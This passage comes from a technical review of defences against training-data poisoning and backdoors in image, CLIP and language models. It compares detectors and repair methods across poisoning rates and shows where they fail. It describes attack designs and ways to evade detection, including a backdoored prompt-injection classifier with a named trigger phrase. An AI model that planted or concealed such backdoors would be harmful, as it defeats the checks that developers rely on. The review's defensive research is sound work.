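If these methods used the same rule at 50% contamination, each discarded 37,500 of the 50,000 images. Discarding that many at random would catch 75% of the poison. Spectral Signatures caught only 68% against BadNets and 62% against Blended, so its ranking was worse than chance, as theory predicts when poison dominates the target class. The 12,500 images it kept would be 64% poisoned in the BadNets test and 77% in the Blended test, up from 50% before filtering.

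Spectral Signatures did much better at 20%, although poison should already make up about 71% of the target class at that rate. The rule would discard more images than the class contains, so the defence may have succeeded by deleting most of the class. In that case, recall would be high even with a reversed ranking, but few clean images of the class would remain.

Pan and colleagues gave SPECTRE, Beatrix, STRIP and Confusion Training the same 1,000 clean images as ASSET, so SPECTRE did not have to work out from the poisoned data what clean images look like. Its recall of 99% at 50% contamination seems to contradict the argument that it needs a clean majority, but it does not show that a filter without trusted data can cope with a poisoned majority.

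Activation Clustering had no trusted set, and its 97% recall at 50% contamination is harder to explain. If it deleted the smaller cluster in each class, it should have removed the clean images in the target class and kept the poison. Without the false positive rate, it is unclear whether the method separated the two groups or flagged nearly everything.

#### A test at 20% that includes false positives

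Pan and colleagues reported false positives at a 20% poisoning rate when they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned the whole network on data poisoned with BadNets, but only the last layer on data poisoned with Blended.

| Detector | BadNets: recall | BadNets: false positives | Blended: recall | Blended: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 82.3% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 34.6% |
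| SPECTRE | 85.1% | 16.2% | 68.5% | 20.4% |
| Beatrix | 64.4% | 19.1% | 13.1% | 31.4% |
| Activation Clustering | 21.6% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 46.9% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 59.8% | 22.6% | 49.3% | 25.2% |
| STRIP | 92.3% | 10.6% | 67.1% | 16.8% |
| Confusion Training | 94.6% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ASSET | 98.7% | 1.0% | 99.2% | 0.1% |

The Blended results closely match the predicted reversal. Activation Clustering flagged almost half of the clean images and hardly any poisoned ones, as it would if it deleted the smaller cluster in every class. Spectral Signatures discarded 30% of the data but caught only 12% of the poison.

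Confusion Training failed differently, by flagging no images. It flags images only in classes that seem to contain two groups, and it may have found no such class. But at 20% contamination on STL-10, another collection of photographs, it caught 98.7% of the Blended poison and flagged 6.6% of the clean images.

The BadNets results show again how little poison a backdoor needs. The attack still succeeded 93% of the time after Confusion Training removed 94.6% of the poison, but only 10% of the time after ASSET removed 98.7%.

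Pan and colleagues also put four attacks with different target classes into CIFAR-10 at once, poisoning 21% of the images. Confusion Training caught between 82% and 99.6% of the poison from each attack, with 1.2% false positives. Yet it caught only 63% of the Blended poison when Blended was the only attack and made up 20% of the data, so how the poison is divided among classes seems to matter at least as much as the overall rate. Anti-Backdoor Learning found 90% of the BadNets poison in the mixture but less than 7% of the poison from each of the other three attacks, presumably because the network learned BadNets faster.

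### How far ASSET's results can be trusted

ASSET has the best record in these tests, but its own designers ran them. The evidence on its false positives is good but incomplete. At a 20% poisoning rate, it flagged 0.03% of the clean images in one BadNets test with a network trained from scratch. For the same attack at 5%, Pan and colleagues give 0.55% in one place and 5.24% in another, with the same recall, so one figure may be a misprint. They do not give a false positive rate at 50% poisoning, but even if ASSET had flagged 20% of the clean images in that case, the developer would still have 20,000 clean images and only a few poisoned ones.

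ASSET was also tested on text, using a language model fine-tuned on short film reviews. With 10% of the reviews poisoned, ASSET found all the poisoned reviews and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Activation Clustering found 80% of the poisoned reviews and flagged 18% of the clean ones. The attack succeeded 10% of the time after filtering with ASSET and 68% after filtering with Activation Clustering.

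ASSET's performance depends more on the source of its trusted images than on their number. Ten clean images were enough for 98% recall against BadNets at 5% contamination. When Pan and colleagues replaced the trusted CIFAR-10 images with images from elsewhere, recall was 98.6% with CIFAR-100 and 87.3% with STL-10. With photographs of traffic signs, ASSET found no poison and flagged every clean image. Trusted images from outside the dataset therefore need to resemble its clean data closely.

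A few poisoned images in the trusted set are even more damaging. One poisoned image in 1,000 reduced recall from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten reduced it to 0.16%.

Lin and colleagues, who designed the rival detector RPP, report much weaker results for ASSET on handwritten digits with unequal class sizes. When one class was twice the size of each of the other nine, ASSET caught 88% of the poison but flagged 38% of the clean images. When it was 100 times their size, ASSET caught 33% of the poison and flagged 53% of the clean images. Like Pan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues have an interest in a comparison that favours their own detector. But their test covers unequal classes, which are common in practice and absent from CIFAR-10.

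### Finding isolated images in web data

Large collections of images and captions from the web have no class labels, so a detector cannot examine one class at a time. CLIP trains on such data by teaching one network to represent images and another to represent captions, so that an image and its own caption get similar representations. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, show that poisoning 0.01% of the pairs can be enough for a backdoor that works every time. That is about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs in their copy of the CC3M collection.

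The method looks for poisoned images by measuring how isolated each image is. It trains CLIP on the suspect data, draws random batches of 1,024 image-text pairs, and measures the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. Poisoned images lie close to one another because they share a trigger, but far from everything else. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. All its neighbours are then clean and distant, so it stands out.

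This stops working if the batch contains too many poisoned images for the chosen k. Suppose k is 16:

| Poisoning rate | Expected poisoned images in a batch of 1,024 | The 16th nearest neighbour of a poisoned image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | Clean and distant |
| 0.1% | 1 | Clean and distant |
| 1% | 10 | Usually clean and distant |
| 10% | 102 | Poisoned and close |

At 10% contamination, the poisoned images would look less isolated than the clean ones. If the detector ranked every poisoned image as less suspicious than every clean image, its AUROC would be 0, which is worse than guessing. Raising k above about 102 would solve the problem, because each poisoned image would then have fewer than k poisoned neighbours.

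However, k must also be smaller than the number of clean images in the batch, or the k-th neighbour of a clean image will be a distant poisoned one. At 10% poisoning, k can be anywhere between about 102 and 922. At 50%, the two limits meet and no value of k works. The method therefore needs a clean majority in the batch, and a developer who doesn't know the poisoning rate may choose the wrong k even at much lower poisoning rates.

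#### Comparing an image with its neighbours

Raw distance can mislead because some clean images lie in sparse regions. Huang and colleagues therefore also test a score called SLOF, which compares each image q with its k nearest neighbours:

SLOF(q) = average over neighbours o of [k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)]

Here k-dist is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 10 for a suspect image and 4 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2.5. An image about as isolated as its neighbours scores close to 1. A variant called DAO raises each neighbour's ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data have near that neighbour.

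These scores also fail if k is too small, but the signal disappears instead of reversing. All the neighbours of a poisoned image would then be poisoned and equally crowded, so the ratio would be close to 1, the same as for an ordinary clean image.

In a controlled experiment, Huang and colleagues found that as the poisoning rate rose, the distance to the k-th neighbour stayed fairly stable for clean images but fell sharply for poisoned ones. They nevertheless report that local outlier methods can identify poison consistently at rates up to 10%. With batches of this size, doing so using raw distance should require k above 100.

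At contamination rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, SLOF and DAO had an AUROC of at least 0.97 against all ten attacks when CLIP used a ResNet-50 network for images. The loss-based ranking from Anti-Backdoor Learning scored between 0.28 and 0.64, often no better than guessing. When a vision transformer replaced ResNet-50, DAO's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other network on what remains.

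They also removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP. This brought the success rate of most attacks below 1% and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The filter deleted about 230,000 pairs to remove between 230 and 2,300 poisoned ones. This does little harm in web data because many outliers are useless anyway, such as pictures that contain only the message "this image is no longer available". A fixed cut of 10% cannot remove all the poison once the poisoning rate exceeds 10%, however well the detector ranks the pairs.

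The same scores uncovered an apparently accidental backdoor in CC3M. The collection contains 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption, about 0.03% of the total. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from CLIP models and added it to ordinary photographs. Their own model then gave the photographs the cake label 92% of the time, and a publicly released model did so 99% of the time.

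### CASCADE and poisoning rates up to 10%

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, propose CASCADE, a detector that uses captions instead of distances between images. In most of the attacks they test, the attacker replaces the captions with stock sentences about a target such as bananas, so many of the poisoned captions resemble one another and don't fit their images.

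CASCADE uses both facts. First, a captioning model estimates the representation of a suitable caption for each image, and the detector measures how much worse the actual caption fits the image. The 100 pairs with the largest mismatch become a reference set of probable poison. CASCADE sets aside pairs that fit well as clean, then flags the remaining pairs whose captions are similar to those in the reference set.

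This does not require poisoned images to be isolated, so a crowd of them can't hide its members from one another. Chen and colleagues report recall above 98% against five attacks at poisoning rates between 0.3% and 0.6%. At higher rates they give only the AUROC, for eight attacks:

| Poisoning rate | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.993 | 0.9999 |
| 4% | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| 6% | 0.976 | 0.987 |
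| 8% | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| 10% | 0.968 | 0.981 |

AUROC declines only gradually, but it does not measure whether a backdoor would survive filtering. If 230 poisoned pairs are enough to implant a backdoor and 10% of 2.3 million pairs are poisoned, the detector must catch at least 99.9% of them. With an AUROC of 0.968, catching every poisoned pair would require flagging at least 3.2% of the clean ones, and the share could be much higher. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, 99.9% recall would mean flagging about two thirds of the clean data. Chen and colleagues do not report the attack success rate after filtering at these higher contamination rates. At 0.5%, CASCADE reduced the average success rate from 80% to 0.12%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

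The eight attacks also don't include the label-consistent attack, one of the two on which CASCADE did worst at 0.5%. CASCADE's AUROC on it was 0.945, and catching all the poison meant flagging 11.5% of the clean pairs. An informed attacker can also make detection harder. When Chen and colleagues varied the wording of the poisoned captions and chose a trigger that made the images resemble the target, the average share of clean pairs flagged to catch all the poison at 0.5% rose from 5.8% to 11.4%.

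CASCADE provides a statistical guarantee that limits the chance of accepting a poisoned pair in the second stage to a level the developer chooses, for example 5%. The guarantee assumes that the reference set is a fair sample of the poison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximately true, because the detector selects the pairs with the worst mismatch. With 100 reference pairs, the strictest usable limit is 1 in 101, so the guaranteed recall is at most about 99%. At a 10% poisoning rate, missing 1% of the poison would leave about 2,300 poisoned pairs, ten times the number that Huang and colleagues needed for a working backdoor.

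Some of the published figures also need checking. The AUROC values for BadNets and another attack, mmPoison, are identical to four decimal places at all five rates, which suggests a copying error. In the comparison at 0.5%, Chen and colleagues report that DAO could catch all the Blended poison while flagging 3.3% of the clean pairs. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.967, but the reported value is 0.845. CASCADE's advantage over DAO is therefore less certain than the published averages suggest.

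## Defences that get easier as the poisoning rate rises

A filter has to catch nearly every poisoned sample, which gets harder as their number grows. Other defences look for the backdoor's effect on the network, and more poison usually makes that effect stronger. Some of these defences keep the network from learning the backdoor, some repair a trained model, and some only detect that a model has a backdoor.

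A training batch of 128 images contains about one poisoned image at a poisoning rate of 1%, 13 at 10% and 64 at 50%. The poisoned images all push the network to link the trigger with the same label, so their gradients add up, while the gradients of clean images point in many directions and partly cancel.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack. The gradients of poisoned images agreed with one another more than those of clean images at every poisoning rate, but at 0.1% there were too few poisoned images to dominate training. As the rate rose, the loss on poisoned images fell faster, and the network became less likely to forget the ones it had already learned. With the BadNets attack, however, the network sometimes learned poisoned images more slowly than clean ones, perhaps because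 the attack's pattern is so small that the random changes made to each image during training disrupt it.

### A decoy branch that absorbs the backdoor

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, use this early learning to divert the backdoor into a part of the network that the developer later throws away. The method needs no trusted data:

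1. Add a small side branch that runs from the image straight to the final classifier, in parallel with the main network. For a 16-layer network, the branch has only two convolutional blocks.
2. Train both branches together for one epoch. The side branch is too simple to recognise birds well, but it quickly learns the trigger.
3. Continue training with extra terms in the loss that push the two branches apart.
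4. Delete the side branch and keep the main network.

During training, the combined prediction is a weighted average of the two branches' predictions. The main network's weight is

w = E_main / (E_main + E_side)

where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The less certain branch therefore gets more weight, which seems backwards. The reason is that the side branch also learns some easy clean images early on. Suppose its entropy on one of these is 0.1 and the main network's is 0.9. The main network then has 90% of the weight, so it must learn the image too. Otherwise that knowledge would disappear with the side branch. When Zhu and colleagues gave the branches equal weights instead, accuracy under a BadNets attack was 82%, compared with 90% for the full method.

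The same rule also exposes the main network to poisoned images that the side branch has already learned. Four extra loss terms counteract this. The first two make the main network and the side branch represent each image differently and make different predictions. The third pushes each one's representations away from the other's average for the class in the previous epoch. The fourth keeps the side branch's representations close to its own previous average, so that it retains the backdoor.

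The main network gives poisoned images a label other than the attacker's, but not necessarily the right one. For one poisoned image that Zhu and colleagues examined, the side branch predicted the attacker's class and the main network predicted a different wrong class, both with almost complete confidence. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't mean that the network classifies triggered images correctly.

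At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on a ResNet-18 network from 94.5% to 0.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. With the smaller 16-layer network, training took 27% longer than normal. Zhu and colleagues also designed three attacks against their own method, and the best succeeded 1.9% of the time.

#### From 1% to 50%

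Zhu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%, and the attack success rate stayed close to zero in most cases. They attribute this to the side branch learning the backdoor sooner when there is more poison. A separate test on ImageNet fits this explanation. They fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on data poisoned with BadNets. With the defence, the attack succeeded 1.26% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate and 0.08% at 10%. Without it, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time at both rates.

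At a 1% poisoning rate, accuracy under BadNets and Blended was somewhat lower than at higher rates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a weak backdoor is harder to distinguish from easily learned clean features, so the side branch also captures some of those features.

The result at a 50% poisoning rate is notable because, if the attacker relabels images, the target class then contains far more poisoned images than clean ones. This defeats filters that look for a suspicious minority. The decoy branch doesn't need most of the class to be clean, because it responds to how easily the network learns a pattern.

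Two attacks did reduce ordinary accuracy at high rates. Accuracy fell under WaNet once the poisoning rate exceeded 30%, and under Dynamic, which gives each image its own trigger, once it exceeded 40%. Both attacks also add triggers to some images without changing their labels, which makes the backdoor respond more precisely to the right trigger. Zhu and colleagues do not count these images in the poisoning rate, but they leave fewer untouched images to learn from:

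| Attack | Stated poisoning rate | Extra images with a trigger and the correct label | Untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets or Blended | 50% | None | 50% |
| WaNet | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| WaNet | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Dynamic | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Dynamic | 50% | 10% | 40% |

In both cases, accuracy began to fall when less than half of the dataset was untouched. No other attack in the sweep altered more than half of the dataset. WaNet's 50% rate would be 70% if it included every image the attacker altered. Zhu and colleagues define the rate for clean-label attacks as a share of the target class, so 50% is only 5% of CIFAR-10.

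The method is also sensitive to the size of the side branch. Under WaNet at a 10% poisoning rate, the results were:

| Side branch | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Two blocks (the standard design) | 1.3% | 88.9% |
| Three blocks | 80.4% | 88.5% |
| Two blocks, without the mechanism that focuses on key regions | 81.4% | 88.8% |

A branch that is too weak fails to capture the complex trigger, while one that is too strong becomes confident so quickly that the weighting rule sends the poisoned images to the main network. Accuracy is almost the same in every row, so a developer who didn't know the trigger could not tell from an ordinary test whether the defence had worked. The branch's size hardly mattered against simpler attacks such as BadNets and Blended.

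### Repairing a model after training

A developer who already has a poisoned model can try to remove the backdoor, usually with a small set of clean data. Wu and colleagues tested 16 defences, including several of this kind, against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They found several different patterns:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success after the defence, as the poisoning rate rises |
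|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse | Retrain the model on clean data, in some cases after other steps | Rises at first, then falls sharply |
| ANP, I-BAU | Remove sensitive neurons, or unlearn reconstructed triggers | Fairly low at all five rates, except for a few attacks |
| Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, D-BR, D-ST, DBD | Sort the training samples into clean and suspicious | Rises in most cases |
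| CLP | Removes neurons with unusual weights, using no data | Rises in most cases |
| EP, BNP | Remove neurons with unusual activations | Varies with the attack |

Like the detectors Pan and colleagues tested, the sample-sorting methods miss more poisoned images at higher poisoning rates, so they do worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that CLP does worse because more neurons take part in the backdoor, which makes it harder to remove them all without damaging the model.

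The first row of the table shows the clearest benefit from more poison. To explain it, Wu and colleagues examined ordinary fine-tuning against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, the label-consistent attack. They fine-tuned the model on 2,500 clean images, equal to 5% of the training set. Fine-tuning changed the network's activations on poisoned images much more at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5%, and it removed more of the backdoor.

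Their explanation is that a heavily poisoned model has more left to learn from clean data. Before the repair, the model trained at 5% poisoning classified 99% of the 2,500 images correctly, so fine-tuning changed its parameters little. The model trained at 10% got only 92% right, and fine-tuning changed its parameters more, which also disrupted the backdoor.

The gap between 99% and 92% may have a simpler explanation. Wu and colleagues describe the poisoning rate as a share of the whole dataset, so a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 10% would alter every image in the target class. The network would never see an ordinary image of that class during training and might fail to recognise one in testing. If it misclassified all of them and classified everything else correctly, its accuracy would be 90%, close to the 92% they measured. The clean fine-tuning set would then give the network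 its first ordinary images of the class, about 250 of them.

Wu and colleagues give two other examples of more poison helping a defence, both also from clean-label attacks. Against the SIG attack, ANP removed 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%, and the poisoned images no longer formed a single group in the repaired network. Against the label-consistent attack, the low-loss isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning picked out 500 clean images at 5% and 500 poisoned ones at 10%. If the attacker had altered the entire class at 10%, we could infer little from these examples about attacks that relabel images from other classes.

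The sweep also stops at 10%, and the explanation based on fine-tuning suggests that the benefit has a limit. As clean data become scarce, the poisoned model knows less about the normal task and has to learn more during the repair. In the extreme case, the poisoned model contributes almost nothing, and the developer is effectively training a new model on the 2,500 clean images.

### Detecting that a finished model has a backdoor

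Someone who has downloaded a model may only want to know whether to reject it. This is easier than recovering a clean model, because a detector can succeed even if the training set contained too little clean data to learn the task. Neither the decoy branch nor the repairs in BackdoorBench have been shown to recover an accurate model when clean data are a small minority, and the detection studies do not cover recovery.

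For each class, many detectors search for an input that the model assigns to that class as strongly as possible. A trigger makes such an input easier to find, so the attacker's target class should stand out. But an ordinary class with very distinctive features may also stand out, particularly when a low poisoning rate weakens the trigger's effect.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this by suppressing each class's normal features during the search. Suppose the search reaches a score of 14 for both "truck" and "bird", so neither class stands out. The "truck" score comes entirely from the normal features of trucks, while 9 points of the "bird" score come from the normal features of birds and 5 from a trigger. If the search can't use normal features, the "truck" score drops to about zero and the "bird"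 score to 5.

Their best detector starts from an existing one, MMBD, which looks for the input with the largest margin between one class's score and the next highest. The new version minimises

−(score of the class − highest score of any other class) + λ × similarity

where the similarity is between the network's representation of the input and the normal features of the class, estimated from ten clean images. A larger λ suppresses those features more strongly.

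To make detection hard, Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned CIFAR-10 models per attack and ran each detector five times on each model. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the correct target class.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Correct results, MMBD | Correct results, with normal features suppressed |
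|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| BadNets | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Bpp, which reduces the number of colours | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| Dynamic | 5% | 76% | 84% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% | 76% |

These rows can't show the effect of the poisoning rate because the attack changes too. But when Yang and colleagues repeated the tests for WaNet, Dynamic and the label-consistent attack at higher poisoning rates, detection rates were high. They conclude that the earlier low figures were largely due to unusually low poisoning rates.

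Two older detectors show a similar difference, though the figures come from separate studies. The original UNICORN paper reports detecting 95% of BadNets models at a 5% poisoning rate, while Yang and colleagues measured 54% at 0.1%. For BTI-DBF, the figures were 100% and 72%, but the 72% is of little use because BTI-DBF also flagged every clean model in Yang and colleagues' tests.

More poison does not always make a backdoor easier to detect. Yang and colleagues also designed an attack that targets images from a single source class. The attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes but keeps their labels correct, so the network learns to respond to the trigger only on the source class. With BadNets, these additional images raised the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the best detector's success fell from 96% to 70%. Extra poison helps the defender when it strengthens the link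 between the trigger and the target label. Here it made the link more selective, as the correctly labelled trigger images in WaNet and Dynamic do.

#### Language-model adapters with up to 50 poisoned examples

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) varied the amount of poison in smaller steps. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters that specialises an existing language model for a task. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unwanted instructions into a model's input. The attacker added up to 50 injection prompts to the 546 clean training examples and labelled them harmless. Each added prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

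The detector works even when the trigger is unknown. It puts each of about 20 candidate phrases in front of known injection prompts and measures how often the adapter classifies the result as harmless. One of its two scores is the gap between the highest rate for any phrase and the average rate. The table gives this gap for two lists of phrases, neither of which includes the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Share of the training set | Attack success with the trigger | Gap, list with other RFC references | Gap, list with no RFC references |
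|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.5 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 15 | 2.7% | 25% | 22 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 3.5% | 53% | 45 points | 5.4 points |
| 25 | 4.4% | 100% | 72 points | 32 points |
| 50 | 8.4% | 100% | 71 points | 28 points |

With five poisoned examples, the backdoor does not work and the detector finds nothing. As the number of poisoned examples rises, the attack becomes more reliable and easier to detect, and both trends level off at about 25 examples. The adapter's ordinary accuracy stays around 95% throughout.

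More poisoned examples also made the backdoor respond to more phrases. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC references triggered it about half as often as the exact trigger did. With 50, they triggered it 96% of the time, so a defender could find the backdoor without guessing the exact phrase. Wu and colleagues found that image backdoors also generally respond to more variations of the trigger at higher poisoning rates.

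Lelle also tested the detector on 30 adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples and on four clean ones. With other RFC references on the list, the detector separated the two groups perfectly. Without them, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the score, and missed only adapters with fewer than 20 poisoned examples. It flagged no clean adapters in either case, but four are too few to establish a low false positive rate, especially since Lelle set the thresholds on the same four.

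The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the model. In a version with seven billion parameters, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with five poisoned examples and nearly always with 15. The detector still worked with its original threshold.

The type of trigger matters too. When Lelle used a longer phrase made of common words, 25 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 79%, but the backdoor did not respond to any of the other kinds of phrase on the list, and the gap score failed completely.

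## Fine-tuning data for language models that are half or wholly poisoned

Lelle detected the backdoor in language-model adapters more easily as the number of poisoned examples grew, but poisoned at most 8.4% of the training data. Das and colleagues poisoned up to 100%. They assumed that the attacker is a malicious model builder and measured how well two defences protect the people who download the model.

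### Repairing a model whose builder poisoned all of the data

Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with seven billion parameters. Das and colleagues fine-tuned it to generate positive or negative text about one of three subjects: abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI.

They tested five attacks. In two of them, CBA and EmbedX, the bias appears only when the prompt contains particular words. In the other three, the prompt's subject is the trigger. One of these, Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), uses slanted answers written by GPT-4. The other two use answers from Llama itself, one with standard supervised fine-tuning and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

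The first defence, CROW, tries to repair the suspect model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and CROW is based on the finding that a trigger makes the model's internal activations change erratically from one layer to the next. CROW fine-tunes the model to make these changes more consistent.

The second defence, CleanGen, corrects the suspect model's output without changing the model. It compares the probability that the model gives each token with the probability given by a second model that the user trusts. If the suspect model gives a token a far higher probability, CleanGen uses the trusted model's token instead.

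The table gives the average negativity of the answers across the three subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the attacks. The original model scored 0.13.

| Attack | Defence | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | None | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| | CROW | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| | CleanGen | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
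| | CROW | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| | CleanGen | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| CBA | None | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| | CROW | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| | CleanGen | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Against VPI, CROW did worse as the poisoning rate rose. At 5% it made the model slightly less negative, but at 33% and above it left the model more negative than before. Das and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning embeds the bias more firmly. In image models, by contrast, heavy poisoning often made repair by fine-tuning easier.

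CROW can still work when the poisoning rate is high. When all of the data was poisoned, supervised fine-tuning produced a model about as negative as VPI did, and CROW removed that bias completely. The two attacks differ in who wrote the answers. Das and colleagues attribute VPI's strength to GPT-4's better writing, which might also explain why VPI's bias was harder to remove, but they did not test this separately.

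Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect when half of the data was poisoned, but a large one when all of it was. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same jump, with negativity rising from 0.13 at 50% poisoning to 0.44 at 100%. A fully poisoned dataset contains no ordinary examples, so nothing in it teaches the model to stay neutral on other subjects. The model may therefore have become more negative in general instead of acquiring a true backdoor. The published scores cover only answers about the chosen subject, so they don't show which of these happened.

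The experiments show little about favourable bias because the original model was already so positive that no attack brought its score below 0.10. In one case, CROW turned a model that should have favoured its subject into a clearly negative one, with a score of 0.36.

#### What the two defences cost

CROW also damaged the models' general ability. Das and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 46%. After CROW, negatively biased models averaged between 29% and 40%, depending on the attack. The poisoning rate made little difference to this loss.

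CleanGen brought negativity back to roughly its original level at every rate, and MMLU scores stayed between 44% and 48%. (The averages printed for two of the attacks are about 24%, which doesn't match the individual results.) CleanGen's main practical drawback is that the user has to run two models at once.

But CleanGen had an unusual advantage in this test, because the trusted model was the same Llama model before the attacker fine-tuned it. A user who has that model could use it instead of the suspect one. CleanGen is worth running only if the fine-tuned model has an additional skill, such as writing better code. The user would then need CleanGen to replace the biased tokens without replacing those that reflect the new skill. Das and colleagues leave such skills to future work.

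CleanGen's success when 100% of the fine-tuning data is poisoned is consistent with the limits on learning from a poisoned majority, because the trusted model supplies information that the poisoned data can't provide.

### Ordinary-looking data in which every example is poisoned

A developer who buys or generates fine-tuning data can inspect it before training. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such inspection works against an attack that passes a preference from one model to another through ordinary-looking answers. Unless otherwise stated, every example in the paper's datasets is poisoned.

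They used up to 52,000 prompts from Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions, and four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They fine-tuned four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The attack success rate, which is the share of answers that name the target, was about 0.25% after training on clean data.

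Draganov and colleagues mainly tested two filters. A word-frequency filter flags examples containing words much more common in the suspect data than in a reference dataset. A language-model judge evaluates the examples and selects which to remove. Each filter had an ordinary version and an informed version, which used far more information than a real developer could expect to have. The informed word filter used a clean dataset that differed from the suspect one only in the poison, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target.

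They also tried paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrites every answer. For data written by Gemma 3, the table gives the range of flagged examples across the four targets and the average attack success rate across all 16 combinations of model and target.

| Defence | Examples flagged | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51% |
| Random deletion of a tenth of the data | 10% | 56% |
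| Word frequency, ordinary | 4.1% to 5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3% to 5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, ordinary | 0.1% to 1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4% to 5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | None; rewrites every answer | 36% |

Every example is poisoned, so the share flagged is also the recall, and it never exceeded 5.8%. On a clean dataset, the ordinary word filter flagged 3.6% of the examples and the ordinary judge flagged 7.8%, a larger share than the judge flagged of the poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues calibrated the word filter to flag about 5% of ordinary data, so its figures are close to what it would produce without any poison.

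The filters work against cruder attacks. Both ordinary versions caught every poisoned example in a dataset where the attacker had inserted the word "BadMagick". Both informed versions caught every poisoned example in an attack that gives a model the persona of Hitler. The informed judge also caught every poisoned example in a third attack, based on Israeli dishes, but the informed word filter caught none.

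Paraphrasing was the only defence with a clear effect on Phantom Transfer. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the attack succeeded less often after paraphrasing than after random deletion. Paraphrasing therefore seems to remove part of the signal, but the attack's 36% success rate is still far above the rate for clean data.

The differences between the other rows are too small to mean much, because individual results varied widely and Draganov and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat every training run. For example, Stalin appeared in 2% of OLMo 2's answers with no defence and in 35% after the random deletion, which should not have strengthened the attack. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test this with human reviewers.

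### Why there is nothing to contrast at 100%

Clustering and spectral filters compare each sample with the rest of the dataset, so they have no clean group for comparison when every sample is poisoned. A clustering filter can still split the data in two, but the split might reflect the difference between short and long answers, or between code and prose. A filter that ranks samples by their distance from the average would remove the most unusual ones, which are no more poisoned than the others.

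When every example in a fine-tuning dataset is poisoned, any examples that a filter keeps are poisoned too. Out of 50,000 examples, a filter that catches 6% leaves 47,000, one that catches 99% leaves 500, and a perfect filter leaves none. It is therefore more useful to decide whether to reject the whole dataset than to filter it.

Draganov and colleagues tested four filters of this kind: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest, which looks for isolated points. After filtering, GPT-4.1 mini named the target between 30% and 82% of the time, depending on the filter and the target. Without a defence, it did so between 46% and 76% of the time.

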